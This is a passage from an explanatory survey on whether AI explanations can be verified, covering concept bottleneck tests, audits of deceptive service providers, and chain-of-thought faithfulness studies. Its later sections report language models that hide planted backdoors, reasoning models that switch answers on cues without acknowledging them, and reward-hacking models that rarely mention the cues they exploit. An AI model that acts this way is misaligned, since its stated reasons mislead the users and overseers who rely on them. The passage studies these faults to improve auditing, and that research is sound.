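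Raman and colleagues also recommend concept embedding models and ProbCBMs, which lowered the adversarial measure on the artificial images from 1.00 to 0.72 and 0.64. The masking results make this recommendation doubtful. On CUB, these models' scores barely moved whichever part the researchers hid, so they were less sensitive to the right region as well as the wrong one. The figures for the artificial shapes in the paper's results table raise the same doubt, although the caption says the researchers skipped masking there. The plain CBM has 0.500 for a concept's own region and 0.052 for others, compared with 0.380 and 0.355 for the concept embedding model.

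Saralajew and colleagues found a more worrying version of the problem when they blurred the body part that each CUB concept describes. A concept embedding model's scores fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than under a random blur and 0.003 more than when an unrelated part was blurred. Yet blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A user comparing the explanations before and after the blur would often see a different species supported by almost the same symbols.

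They ran the same test on their small-patch model from the previous section. Blurring the named part lowered its scores by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with about 0.08 for a random blur. This average, which would suggest a pass, combines very different results for different body parts. Scores for concepts about the head fell by 0.755 when the researchers blurred the head, while scores for concepts about other parts fell by only 0.135 when they blurred those parts. This fits the model's reliance on the head, described earlier. A tester should therefore report results for each concept or body part as well as the average.

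### Edited images and ordinary photographs

No bird in the training set has a black disc where its tail should be, so a score in these tests might change because the disc disrupts the detector rather than because the tail mattered.

Control masks address much of this problem. A disc over the wing is about as strange as a disc over the tail, so a tail concept should still respond more when the tail is covered. Raman and colleagues found the same pattern when they made the mask the average colour of the training images instead of black. They also enlarged the mask over the tail until it visibly distorted the bird, and confident predictions about the tail still changed little. Finally, they added a penalty to the adversarial search to keep the altered image close to the original, and could still find small changes that moved the score by nearly 1.

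The objection is also weaker when a score doesn't fall. If the score for "white tail" stays high after the disc covers the tail, the rest of the image must be enough to produce it, however strange the disc looks. In one example from *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, the scores of several concepts rose after the researchers hid the parts of the bird that those concepts describe, and the model still named the species correctly.

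Another reply is to use unedited photographs. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues did this for CLIP, which supplies the concept scores in many label-free CBMs, in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). They chose a concept closely linked to one class, such as a body part of an animal, and collected three sets of images: the class with the part visible, the same class with the part not visible, and a second class that lacks the part. The table shows CLIP's average score for the concept. The last column is the share of comparisons in which the images without the part scored higher than those with it.

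| Dataset | Same class, part visible | Same class, part not visible | Different class | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

On CUB, changing the class moved the score by almost three points, while whether the part was present made practically no difference. The score put half of the comparisons in the wrong order, as guessing would. The images are ordinary photographs, so strange edits cannot explain the result. However, the experiment tests CLIP's raw scores, and a CBM that trains further on them might do better.

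Unedited images can separate two things only if some of them show one thing without the other. In Heidemann and colleagues' training images, the ring and the faceted ball always appeared together, so Raman and colleagues' in-distribution measure would not have detected the fault. Removing the ring from a single image would have revealed it. Edited images are therefore most useful when the dataset has no natural examples of the two things apart.

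### Can people find a shortcut by reading explanations?

All of these tests require someone to decide what to change. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model's explanations could suggest a suspicion to a tester who didn't already have one. They used ordinary image classifiers and explanations computed after training.

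The researchers planted shortcuts in the training images so that they would know the right answer. One model estimated age from X-rays of hands, and they added a hospital tag to every image of a child who had not reached puberty. They also tried vertical stripes and a blurred background. To check whether a model had learned a shortcut, they added the signal to images without it and measured how often the prediction changed to the associated class. They classed a model as relying on the shortcut if the prediction changed more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it changed less than 10% of the time. This check is an input test, and it works without any explanation once the tester knows what to add.

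The study covered three families of explanation. Feature attribution produces a heatmap of the pixels that influenced the prediction. Concept activation, represented by a method called TCAV, measures how sensitive the prediction is to a concept that the user defines with examples. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced the prediction. The researchers evaluated them with three measures:

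- The known-signal measure compares the shortcut model's explanation of an image containing the signal with an ideal explanation that points only to the signal.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares explanations from the shortcut model and the normal model on images without the signal. If they are very similar, an inspector who sees only such images has no reason to worry.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' explanations on images that contain the signal. If they are very similar, the normal model may appear to use the shortcut too.

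For heatmaps, each measure is a visual similarity score, where 1 means identical. For the hospital tag on the hand X-rays, the four heatmap methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on the known-signal measure, so the tag stood out to anyone looking for it. They also scored between 0.51 and 0.68 on the false-alarm measure, because heatmaps often highlighted the tag even when the model ignored it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes if the user supplied them as concepts, but the other concepts on the list did not reveal the problem.

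The results for unknown signals are less clear. Three of the four heatmap methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 on the cause-for-concern measure, which the researchers class as weak similarity. So the two models' heatmaps did differ on images without the tag. But an inspector normally has only one model, and a slightly unusual heatmap is hard to interpret without a normal model for comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned only some of the participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answer on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

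| Explanation shown | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the shortcut model's median rating from 4 to 3, but people did not reject the model. Only participants who had both the warning and TCAV rejected it. A warning without explanations did not help, with median ratings of 4 for the shortcut model and 3 for the normal one. TCAV's success also depended on the shortcut being among the concepts it tested. The explanations were therefore most useful for confirming an existing suspicion.

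Later the same year, in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues argued that explanations contain more information than people can use. For each planted signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, using images of simple shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from their explanations and tested it on new models. Heatmaps and influential training images gave the best results, especially for images of the affected class that did not contain the signal, which are the kind an inspector would have if they did not already suspect the signal.

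This result gives some reason to be less pessimistic, but it does not solve the problem. The classifier learned from dozens of models that relied on the same signal it later had to detect, so somebody had already identified the shortcut. The experiment does not show that the classifier could recognise a kind of shortcut missing from its training examples. The classifier was also less accurate when the signal was faint noise across the whole image than when it was a square or stripe in one place.

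### Removing a concept and retraining

CBMs may be easier to inspect because they list their concepts. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) ask people to read the list and remove the concepts that should not affect the decision. For example, an expert might remove "beach" and "forest" from a model that separates waterbirds from landbirds.

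Removal alone can damage a model that depends on those concepts. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), removing the contributions of 13 irrelevant concepts from a linear CBM lowered its accuracy on everyday objects from 96.4% to 85.1%. Ordinary retraining can bring in new background concepts, because the biased images are still in the training set. After users removed the background concepts from one of Enouen and Galhotra's bird models, retraining replaced them with "water" and "bamboo".

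Their method, CBDebug, therefore changes the training data as well. It first uses the original model to score every training image for the removed concepts. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the real pairs of concept scores and labels from pairs with the labels shuffled. If η is the probability that a pair comes from the shuffled set, the image receives the weight

u = η / (1 − η).

Suppose half of the birds are waterbirds, and 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. An image of a waterbird then gets a weight of about 0.5 if the background is water and 10 if it is land. With these weights, the background no longer predicts the label. CBDebug also mixes pictures of the unwanted concepts into images with low weights, without changing those images' labels, and then retrains the model.

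The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing combination of class and background after six people marked concepts for removal. MetaShift contains cats and dogs in indoor and outdoor scenes. PIP-Net represents its concepts with patches from training images, while Post-hoc CBM uses written names.

| Dataset | Model | Original | Removal only | Ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
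| Waterbirds | PIP-Net | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| MetaShift | PIP-Net | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

CBDebug had the best result in every row. However, the 51.9% result has a standard deviation of 16 points, and reweighting without the mixed images reached 55.6% on the same task. The improvement suggests that human judgements about concepts can reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut.

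The method works only if the shortcut appears as a concept someone can recognise. The six participants, all computer science graduate students, had been warned in the sense used in the 2022 study. They knew that the models might contain shortcuts, and their instructions gave the example of a model that recognises wolves by the snow behind them. Enouen and Galhotra had also added possible shortcuts such as "beach" and "lake" to Post-hoc CBM's list of concepts, so the list already included the shortcut to be found.

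A misleading symbol may have a sensible name. An expert reviewing the driving model would keep "red light", since red lights are a good reason to stop, and would keep "curved beak" even if it responded to the bird's species. Patches may help, because they give some evidence of what a concept responds to. On Waterbirds, participants agreed on 97.9% of their decisions about PIP-Net's patches but on only 51.4% of their decisions about Post-hoc CBM's written names, though the comparison isn't exact because the two models have different concepts. Even patches can't reveal every shortcut, since some, such as a blurred background, may not look like a concept at all.

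### What a passed test leaves open

A failed input test shows that a symbol depends on something it shouldn't. If "red light" turns off when a pedestrian is removed from an image and nothing else changes, the pedestrian affected the symbol in that image, even if the symbol passes later tests on other images. The tester still doesn't know how often the fault occurs or whether the symbol also responds to other wrong things.

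A passed test covers only the changes someone tried. A tester could vary the weather, the road surface and the parked cars in a thousand photographs, find "red light" steady, and never think of removing a pedestrian. Two tests of the same kind of detector can also give different results. On the eight-shape images, scores varied by only 0.06 between ordinary images with the same concept value once the training data were diverse enough. Yet none of the detectors in the depth experiments scored below 0.4 under adversarial changes. More queries can cover more possibilities, but their value depends on who chooses them, especially if the auditor has reason to distrust the model's operator.

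## Can an outsider verify explanations by queries alone?

The faults described so far come from training, and a developer would presumably want to know about them. But a bank that refuses a loan, or a company that rejects a job application, may have reasons it would rather hide. It controls the decision and the explanation, and can change either if it suspects a test, while the applicant can see only the outputs.

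Most research on this problem concerns explanations that a provider computes separately after the decision, such as a list of the features that mattered most. A CBM's symbols are part of the model itself, but a customer who sees only what a remote service returns has the same difficulty verifying either kind of explanation.

### The bouncer problem

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a remote service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour. He can't admit this because it is illegal, so he gives each person a reason they are likely to accept, such as their white shoes.

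The paper divides an input x = (x_l, x_d) into legitimate features x_l, which the provider is willing to cite, and forbidden features x_d, which it wants to keep out of its explanations. The law may prohibit their use, or they may reveal a business secret, help customers game the system or attract bad press. A classifier C is legitimate if changing the forbidden features never changes its decision.

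Someone who receives an explanation can check that it fits her own case and agrees with the decision. If a bouncer turns her away and blames her white shoes, she can look at her feet, but she can't check whether he turns away everyone in white shoes. A dishonest provider can exploit this. It makes the decision with its real classifier, C, then looks for a second classifier, C′, that uses only legitimate features and gives her the same decision, and bases her explanation on C′.

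Le Merrer and Trédan call this a public relations attack and show that finding a suitable C′ is easy. With two possible decisions, every legitimate classifier gives this person either the real decision or the opposite one. Reversing all of a classifier's decisions turns one kind into the other, so exactly half of all legitimate classifiers give the real decision and can serve as C′. A single explanation therefore can't show whether the provider used forbidden features.

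The attack is especially simple for decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of questions about the input. The provider deletes every question about a forbidden feature and keeps in its place only the branch followed by the person seeking an explanation. In the paper's example, a club turns away people in disguise if they are 60 or older. A 62-year-old in disguise receives a tree that includes the disguise but not her age. The explanation is true of her and agrees with the decision.

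A single explanation can still expose a careless attacker. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) examines language models that classify texts and explain their labels. Some of the models had backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training to force a chosen label. When the trigger changed the label, the text often didn't support the explanation, so comparing the two gave a strong warning after one query. The warning was much weaker when the attack also disguised the explanation.

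### Incoherent pairs

Campaigners can test a bouncer for racial discrimination by sending two people who differ only in skin colour. Le Merrer and Trédan similarly define an incoherent pair as two inputs with identical legitimate features but different decisions. The 62-year-old and a 49-year-old who gets in wearing the same disguise form such a pair. If the disguise were the whole reason for the rejection, the club would have rejected both.

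If the forbidden features affect the decisions, an incoherent pair always exists. Without one, any two people with the same legitimate features would get the same decision, so the decision would depend on those features alone. Trying every possible input would therefore expose any provider that uses forbidden features, but there are usually far too many inputs to try.

To estimate how hard the search is in practice, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 bank customers by 24 features and labels each as a good or bad credit risk. They treated four features as forbidden. For each network, they took 50 customers and replaced each customer's forbidden features with those of each of the other 49 in turn, which made 2,450 altered profiles. If the decision changed, the original and the altered profile formed an incoherent pair.

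The table shows how often this happened and how many pairs a tester would need for a 99% chance of finding at least one. The paper's own counts are higher than those from the plain formula for independent trials,

n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p),

where p is the share of pairs that are incoherent.

| Features changed | Incoherent pairs | Pairs needed, paper's count | Pairs needed, plain formula |
|---|---|---|---|
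| Employment | 1.86% | 490 | 245 |
| Sex and status | 0.27% | 2,555 | 1,703 |
| Age | 1.40% | 368 | 327 |
| Foreigner | 2.27% | 301 | 201 |
| All four | 4.25% | 160 | 106 |

Le Merrer and Trédan do not state the formula behind their counts. They conclude that a user acting alone has little chance of detecting the attack. This is reasonable, since someone applying for one loan has one real profile, and a service can block anyone who sends hundreds of artificial ones. But 160 pairs is a small test for a regulator or a consumer group.

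The number of pairs required also depends on how strongly the model relies on the forbidden features. The researchers did not build these networks to discriminate, and the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.13 percentage points around the 4.25%. If only one pair in a thousand were incoherent, the plain formula would require about 4,600 pairs. A search that finds no incoherent pairs can make heavy reliance on the forbidden features unlikely, but it cannot rule out rare cases.

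Discrimination is also harder to find where few people are accepted. Le Merrer and Trédan consider a disadvantaged group whose acceptance rate is α times that of everyone else. If everyone accepted from that group would also be accepted outside it, the share of incoherent pairs is P(1 − α), where P is the acceptance rate outside the group. Under a US rule of thumb for employment, an α below 0.8 is a sign of discrimination. When α is 0.8 and P is 50%, 10% of pairs are incoherent, and by the plain formula the tester needs 44 pairs. When P is 5%, as for a competitive job, only 1% are incoherent and the tester needs about 460.

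The tester must also know which features to vary. Le Merrer and Trédan cite earlier work that found up to 893 features used to place advertisements on Facebook. A provider also may not need the forbidden feature. If it infers race from postcodes, and postcodes count as legitimate, there will be no incoherent pair even though the decisions depend on inferred race.

### An explanation that fits the decisions and still misleads

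Correlated features also allow a provider to give one misleading explanation of the whole model instead of inventing one for each person. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this with law students. They built a classifier that predicts whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime if granted bail. The classifier used race and gender, which the students had said such a model should not use, and ignored earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court, the two features they most wanted it to use.

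The researchers then wrote three explanations as short sets of if-then rules. Each gave the same answer as the classifier for at least 97% of defendants. They showed each of 41 students either one of these explanations or the classifier's actual rules, and asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Agreement with the classifier | Would trust it |
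|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each row covers only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is too large to be due to sampling error. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

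An explanation that matches a model's decisions may still give the wrong reasons for them, because one feature can stand in for another. In an extreme case that Lakkaraju and Bastani use for a proof, two features are always equal. The model uses the forbidden feature and the explanation uses the other, but their outputs agree on every input that can occur. A tester who is allowed to choose inputs could separate the features by changing only one of them, as with the wings and the blue background earlier.

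### Do equal explanations come with equal decisions?

If a service gives two people the same explanation and opposite decisions, the explanation must be incomplete for at least one of them. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, turn this idea into two measures. Write f(x) for the decision on input x and e(x) for its explanation. Consistency is the probability that another input with the same explanation gets the same decision:

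m_c(x) = Pr(f(x′) = f(x) | e(x′) = e(x)).

Sufficiency replaces the condition with a broader one, that the explanation also applies to x′, whatever explanation x′ actually received:

m_s(x) = Pr(f(x′) = f(x) | e(x) applies to x′).

Suppose a model labels a landscape "savannah" and gives the reason "contains a zebra". Consistency requires the model to give the same label to every image with that explanation. Sufficiency requires the same label for every image that contains a zebra, even if the model gives a different reason, such as "contains a baobab tree".

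The nightclub example shows why both consistency and sufficiency are needed. If the club cites the disguise only to people it rejects, the explanation always comes with the same decision, so consistency is perfect. Sufficiency is imperfect because the disguise also applies to the 49-year-old who got in.

A driving model that shows "red light" for pedestrians passes both checks. It stops for every image on which it shows "red light" and for every image that really contains a red light. Any other symbol swap that preserves the labels under this rule also passes. Someone has to annotate the image to reveal the fault.

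Estimating these measures can take a lot of data, because an explanation must occur at least twice before anyone can compare the decisions that go with it. Dasgupta and colleagues tested this with decision trees that served as their own explanations, so the true value of both measures was 1. A small sample gave an accurate estimate for a tree with 64 possible explanations, but a tree with 2,048 needed 4,300 cases before the estimate reached 0.9. Displayed symbols can have far more combinations (about two million for BDD-OIA's 21 concepts), although most will never occur. If the symbols are displayed as decimal scores, the same explanation may never repeat exactly.

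No method can estimate an explainer's consistency if its explanations never repeat. Dasgupta and colleagues prove this by constructing two explainers that give identical explanations on any finite sample, although one has a consistency of 1 and the other 0.5. They also tested an explainer that highlights every word of a film review. Its true consistency is 1 by definition, but the estimate was 0 because no two reviews were alike.

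Grouping similar explanations by rounding their numbers sometimes makes estimates of consistency more accurate. SHAP, a popular method that gives each feature a numerical share of the prediction, is perfectly consistent by construction. On a census dataset, its estimated consistency was 0.02 with the exact numbers and 0.95 after coarse rounding. On a chess dataset, the estimate stayed at 0 after the same rounding.

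### How many cases does an audit need?

Many explanations claim to hold only in the neighbourhood of one case. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, describe such an explanation as a region R_x around the case x, together with a simple rule g_x that should match the model f inside that region. The local loss is the share of cases in the region where the rule and the model disagree:

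L(x) = Pr(g_x(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ ∈ R_x).

An auditor receives a random sample of cases with their decisions and explanations, as job applicants might if they pooled their rejection and acceptance letters. The auditor must estimate how often the local loss reaches some threshold γ.

The difficulty of verification depends mainly on the locality λ, the smallest share of the data distribution that any one explanation claims to cover. If a region covers one case in a thousand, an auditor has to collect a thousand random cases, on average, to find another one inside it. Until then, the auditor has no data that could contradict the explanation.

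Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove a lower bound for explanations that draw a box around a case and claim the same decision everywhere inside it. For any auditing method, there are a classifier and an explainer for which the method gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time if the number of cases is below

c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε)),

where ε is the larger of the two errors that the auditor tolerates and c₀ and c₁ are constants. When ε is small, this grows almost exactly as 1/λ. Combining weak evidence from many regions does not avoid the bound, because the proof uses classifiers for which a few cases per region give no information about which classifier the provider has.

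They also describe a method that succeeds for any explainer of this general form with about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here ε₁ is the tolerated relative error in the threshold and ε₂ is the tolerated error in the final estimate. This also grows as 1/λ, so locality largely determines the cost of an audit.

To show how small λ can be, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg imagine data spread evenly over three concentric spheres with nearly equal radii. The inner and outer spheres belong to one class and the middle sphere to the other. An explainer draws a ball around a point on the outer sphere and tries to separate the two classes inside it with a straight cut. In a large ball, the spheres curve too much for a straight cut to work. With d features, the explanation either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, which is one case in 81 for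 five features and one in 19,683 for ten. For 24 features, the number in the German Credit data, it would be one in 94 billion, although real customer data need not lie on spheres.

Together, the two results suggest that an auditor would need billions of cases, but they apply to different explainers. The lower bound is for boxes with a constant decision, and the spheres example is for balls with a straight cut. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg say that similar examples exist for boxes, but they do not prove a combined result. The definition of λ is also pessimistic, since a single tiny region makes it small even if every other region is large. In the spheres example, however, the problem affects every point on the outer sphere, which holds a third of the data.

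The bounds also assume that the auditor cannot choose the cases. A tester who can submit her own inputs can place them inside the region, and the theorems do not rule out that she would succeed with far fewer cases. She would still have to know where the region ends, which many explanations do not state, and create inputs that resemble real cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that explanations are trustworthy, and that only an auditor with more access to the model could. Their theorems support this for users who can only pool the decisions they happen to receive.

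Passing such an audit would not be enough for trust either. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call it "necessary but not sufficient", and the bail study provides an example. The third explanation in that study omitted race and gender, but it disagreed with the classifier on only 1.8% of defendants, so it would have passed at almost any threshold. It was also the easiest kind to audit, because it covered all defendants and so had a locality of 1.

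### Where checking is easier

Outsiders have a better chance of verifying explanations when the data has few features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that Anchors, a method that explains a decision with the largest possible box, can give auditable explanations for simple tables. Dasgupta and colleagues applied Anchors to a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. One box around a farm worker contained about 7,438 other records, and the model made the same prediction for about 95% of them. An outsider could collect enough cases to check a box of that size without a special audit.

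Bounds of this kind also describe the worst case, and typical cases can be much easier. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who chooses the inputs and wants to know whether a model is sensitive to one feature, such as gender. For a model that decides by a weighted sum, one query can be enough if the provider returns the nearest input with the opposite decision. The two inputs differ along the direction of the weights, so the feature's value changes exactly when its weight is not zero.

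In the worst case, auditing a decision tree takes a number of queries proportional to the size of the tree. The table shows averages over 1,000 audits of the deepest trees in the experiments, where the explanation is the path through the tree. The last column gives the average for an auditor who ignores explanations and submits random pairs that differ only in the feature.

| Dataset | Feature | Questions and endpoints in the tree | Queries with explanations | Queries with random pairs |
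|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Covertype (forests) | Wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default | Sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

These savings depend on honest explanations. The auditor finds the feature when it appears in a path, and the public relations attack on trees deletes the questions that mention it. Yadav and colleagues assume a truthful provider for their main results and discuss untruthful ones separately. If the provider gives true decisions but may lie about its explanations, an auditor can test a box by sampling cases inside it. Their bound requires about 26,500 cases to measure the box's accuracy to within one percentage point with 99% confidence. If 1% of random pairs reveal the feature, about 460 pairs are enough without any explanations. *XAudit* therefore recommends ignoring the explanations when a provider is likely to lie.

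### When the provider recognises the auditor

Every test so far assumes that the auditor receives the same decisions as ordinary customers. If a provider answers all of the auditor's queries from a different model, the auditor cannot detect this from the answers, as *XAudit* acknowledges. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about scam advertisements in Japan. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the search terms regulators used, ran the same searches itself and deleted the advertisements that appeared.

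A provider may need to change very few answers. Suppose an auditor compares how often a model accepts people from two groups, with 200 people in each. Changing one answer moves a group's acceptance rate by half a percentage point, so a provider that exceeds the permitted gap by one point can pass by changing two answers out of 400. The auditor can include some cases whose real answers it already knows, perhaps because it submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer. With k such cases, n cases in total and m changed answers, the chance of catching the provider is

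1 − (1 − qm/n)^k,

where q is the probability that the provider fails to recognise a known case. Even if it never recognises one, 50 known cases would expose two changed answers only 22% of the time.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) takes a related approach, in which the auditor uses prior knowledge of what a likely set of answers looks like. Godinot and colleagues point out that this works only if the provider does not know exactly what the auditor expects. Their protocol first makes the provider answer a much larger set of cases. The auditor then retrieves only the answers it wants, using a cryptographic technique that hides its selection from the provider. To hide the same unfairness, the provider must falsify many more answers, which makes detection more likely. The paper develops this protocol for decisions, and it would still need to be extended to explanations.

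### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

Le Merrer and Trédan ended their paper with a call for explanations that a provider can prove. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) developed such a system in *ExpProof*. Before answering any queries, the provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, a short string that ties the provider to the model's weights but reveals nothing about them. With each decision, the provider then sends an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model and the agreed method produced the explanation. The proof doesn't reveal the weights either, and the customer's software checks it.

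The agreed method is LIME, which samples points around the input, collects the model's decisions on them and fits a weighted sum of the features to those decisions. The features with the largest weights form the explanation. A provider could cheat by drawing many samples and keeping the one with the most convenient result. To prevent this, the provider commits to one random number in advance and the customer supplies another, and the two numbers together determine the sample. The proof saves time by showing that the fitted weights are a good enough solution, without repeating the calculation that found them.

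The tests covered neural networks and random forests on three standard datasets. For the standard version of LIME on a neural network, generating a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds. Proofs would presumably take much longer for the large image networks that serve as detectors in CBMs.

A commitment defeats the public relations attack, because the provider can no longer invent a new classifier for each customer. But the provider can still train the model it commits to so that LIME produces harmless-looking explanations. A proof that the committed detector reported "red light" also would not show that there was a red light in the street.

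### What European law lets a person demand

In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act entitles a person to a clear explanation of the main elements of a decision that seriously affects her and the role a high-risk AI system played in it. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 at the earliest. Because the right covers only systems classified as high-risk, people may be unable to rely on it before then, even if the article's own date has not changed. Data protection law already provides a similar right. In case C-203/22, which concerned an automated credit check, the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied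 to her data. Providing a complicated formula is not enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the result may be. Such an explanation describes one possible pair of inputs, and neither right lets her query the system to check it. If the company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must give them to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much she may see.

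## Can output tests show whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones?

Many language models write a chain of thought, a step-by-step argument, before they answer, and users can also ask for an explanation afterwards. Readers often treat this text as a record of how the model reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, the figure was 17 of 27.

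Written reasoning restricts the answer much less than a CBM's concepts do. The head of a standard CBM receives only the concept scores, but a language model still has the whole question as input when it answers, along with everything it has written. Its answer can depend on the reasoning, on the question alone, or on both.

### Adding a cue

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) illustrates a test that Turpin and colleagues introduced the same year. A model must say whether 3! (3 × 2 × 1) equals 3 or 6. It works through the multiplication and picks 6. When the tester adds a suggestion that the answer is 3, the model writes that 3! = 3 and picks 3, without mentioning the suggestion. Turpin and colleagues added similar cues to hard reasoning questions. One cue was a set of worked examples in which the right answer was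 always option A. The cues changed answers, but the models rarely mentioned them in their reasoning.

The two prompts resemble one of Le Merrer and Trédan's incoherent pairs, because they differ only in something that should not affect the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a large version of the test on 12 reasoning models, which are models trained to write long chains of thought. It has four steps:

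1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with four options and no cue.
2. It answers the same question with a cue that points to a randomly chosen wrong option. One cue reports that a Stanford professor favours that option.
3. The cue counts as having changed the answer if the second answer differs from the first and matches the cued option.
4. For those cases only, another language model judges whether the reasoning acknowledges the cue.

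With 498 questions and five kinds of written cue, this produced 29,880 runs. The table shows what each combination of results means.

| | Reasoning acknowledges the cue | Reasoning does not acknowledge the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Answer switched to the cued option | 7,161 runs. The cue mattered, and a reader can see that it did. | 3,115 runs. This is evidence of unfaithfulness. |
| Answer did not switch to the cued option | No sign of an omission, but a claim that the cue decided the answer would be false. | No evidence either way. The cue may have had no effect. |

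Young did not judge the runs in the bottom row, which number about 19,600. Only a switched answer with no acknowledgement counts against the explanation. This happened in 30% of the runs with a switched answer but 10% of all runs with a cue, so readers need to know which runs a reported rate covers to interpret it.

Switching to the cued answer without mentioning the cue doesn't always prove that a model's explanation omits its real reason. A model that is unsure between options might change its answer after any alteration to the prompt, and one in three random changes would land on the cued option. Young ran each question only once without a cue. Replacing the cue with an irrelevant sentence would show how often these random changes happen.

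Anthropic's 2025 study of reasoning models used six kinds of cue on questions from the same two exam collections. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the cue in 25% of the relevant cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%. Training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates modestly before they levelled off. Models trained instead to exploit cues for reward mentioned the cues in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

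Young's rates were higher, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, scored 74.8% in Young's and 39% in the other. Young's cues were more explicit and the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the higher rates don't show that newer models give better explanations.

Someone who sees only the final answer learns much less. A keyword search found signs of the cue in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress acknowledgement of the cue. A simpler explanation is that the prompt included an instruction to select one answer but no request for reasons. In either case, a service that hides the chain of thought also hides most of the evidence this test depends on.

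### Mentioning a cue and relying on it

The result also depends on how the reasoning is judged. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 switched answers. A search for telltale phrases found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of them. Passing the remaining cases to a panel of three language models raised the total to 82.6%. When a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning actually depended on the cue, the figure was 69.7%.

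| Cue | Switched answers | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

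A phrase search and a stricter judge differ most in cases involving a professor's opinion. A chain of thought might mention that the professor favours B and then give other reasons for choosing B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but the stricter judge may not. The two methods agreed on 56.5% of these cases, and chance alone would produce agreement on about 54%.

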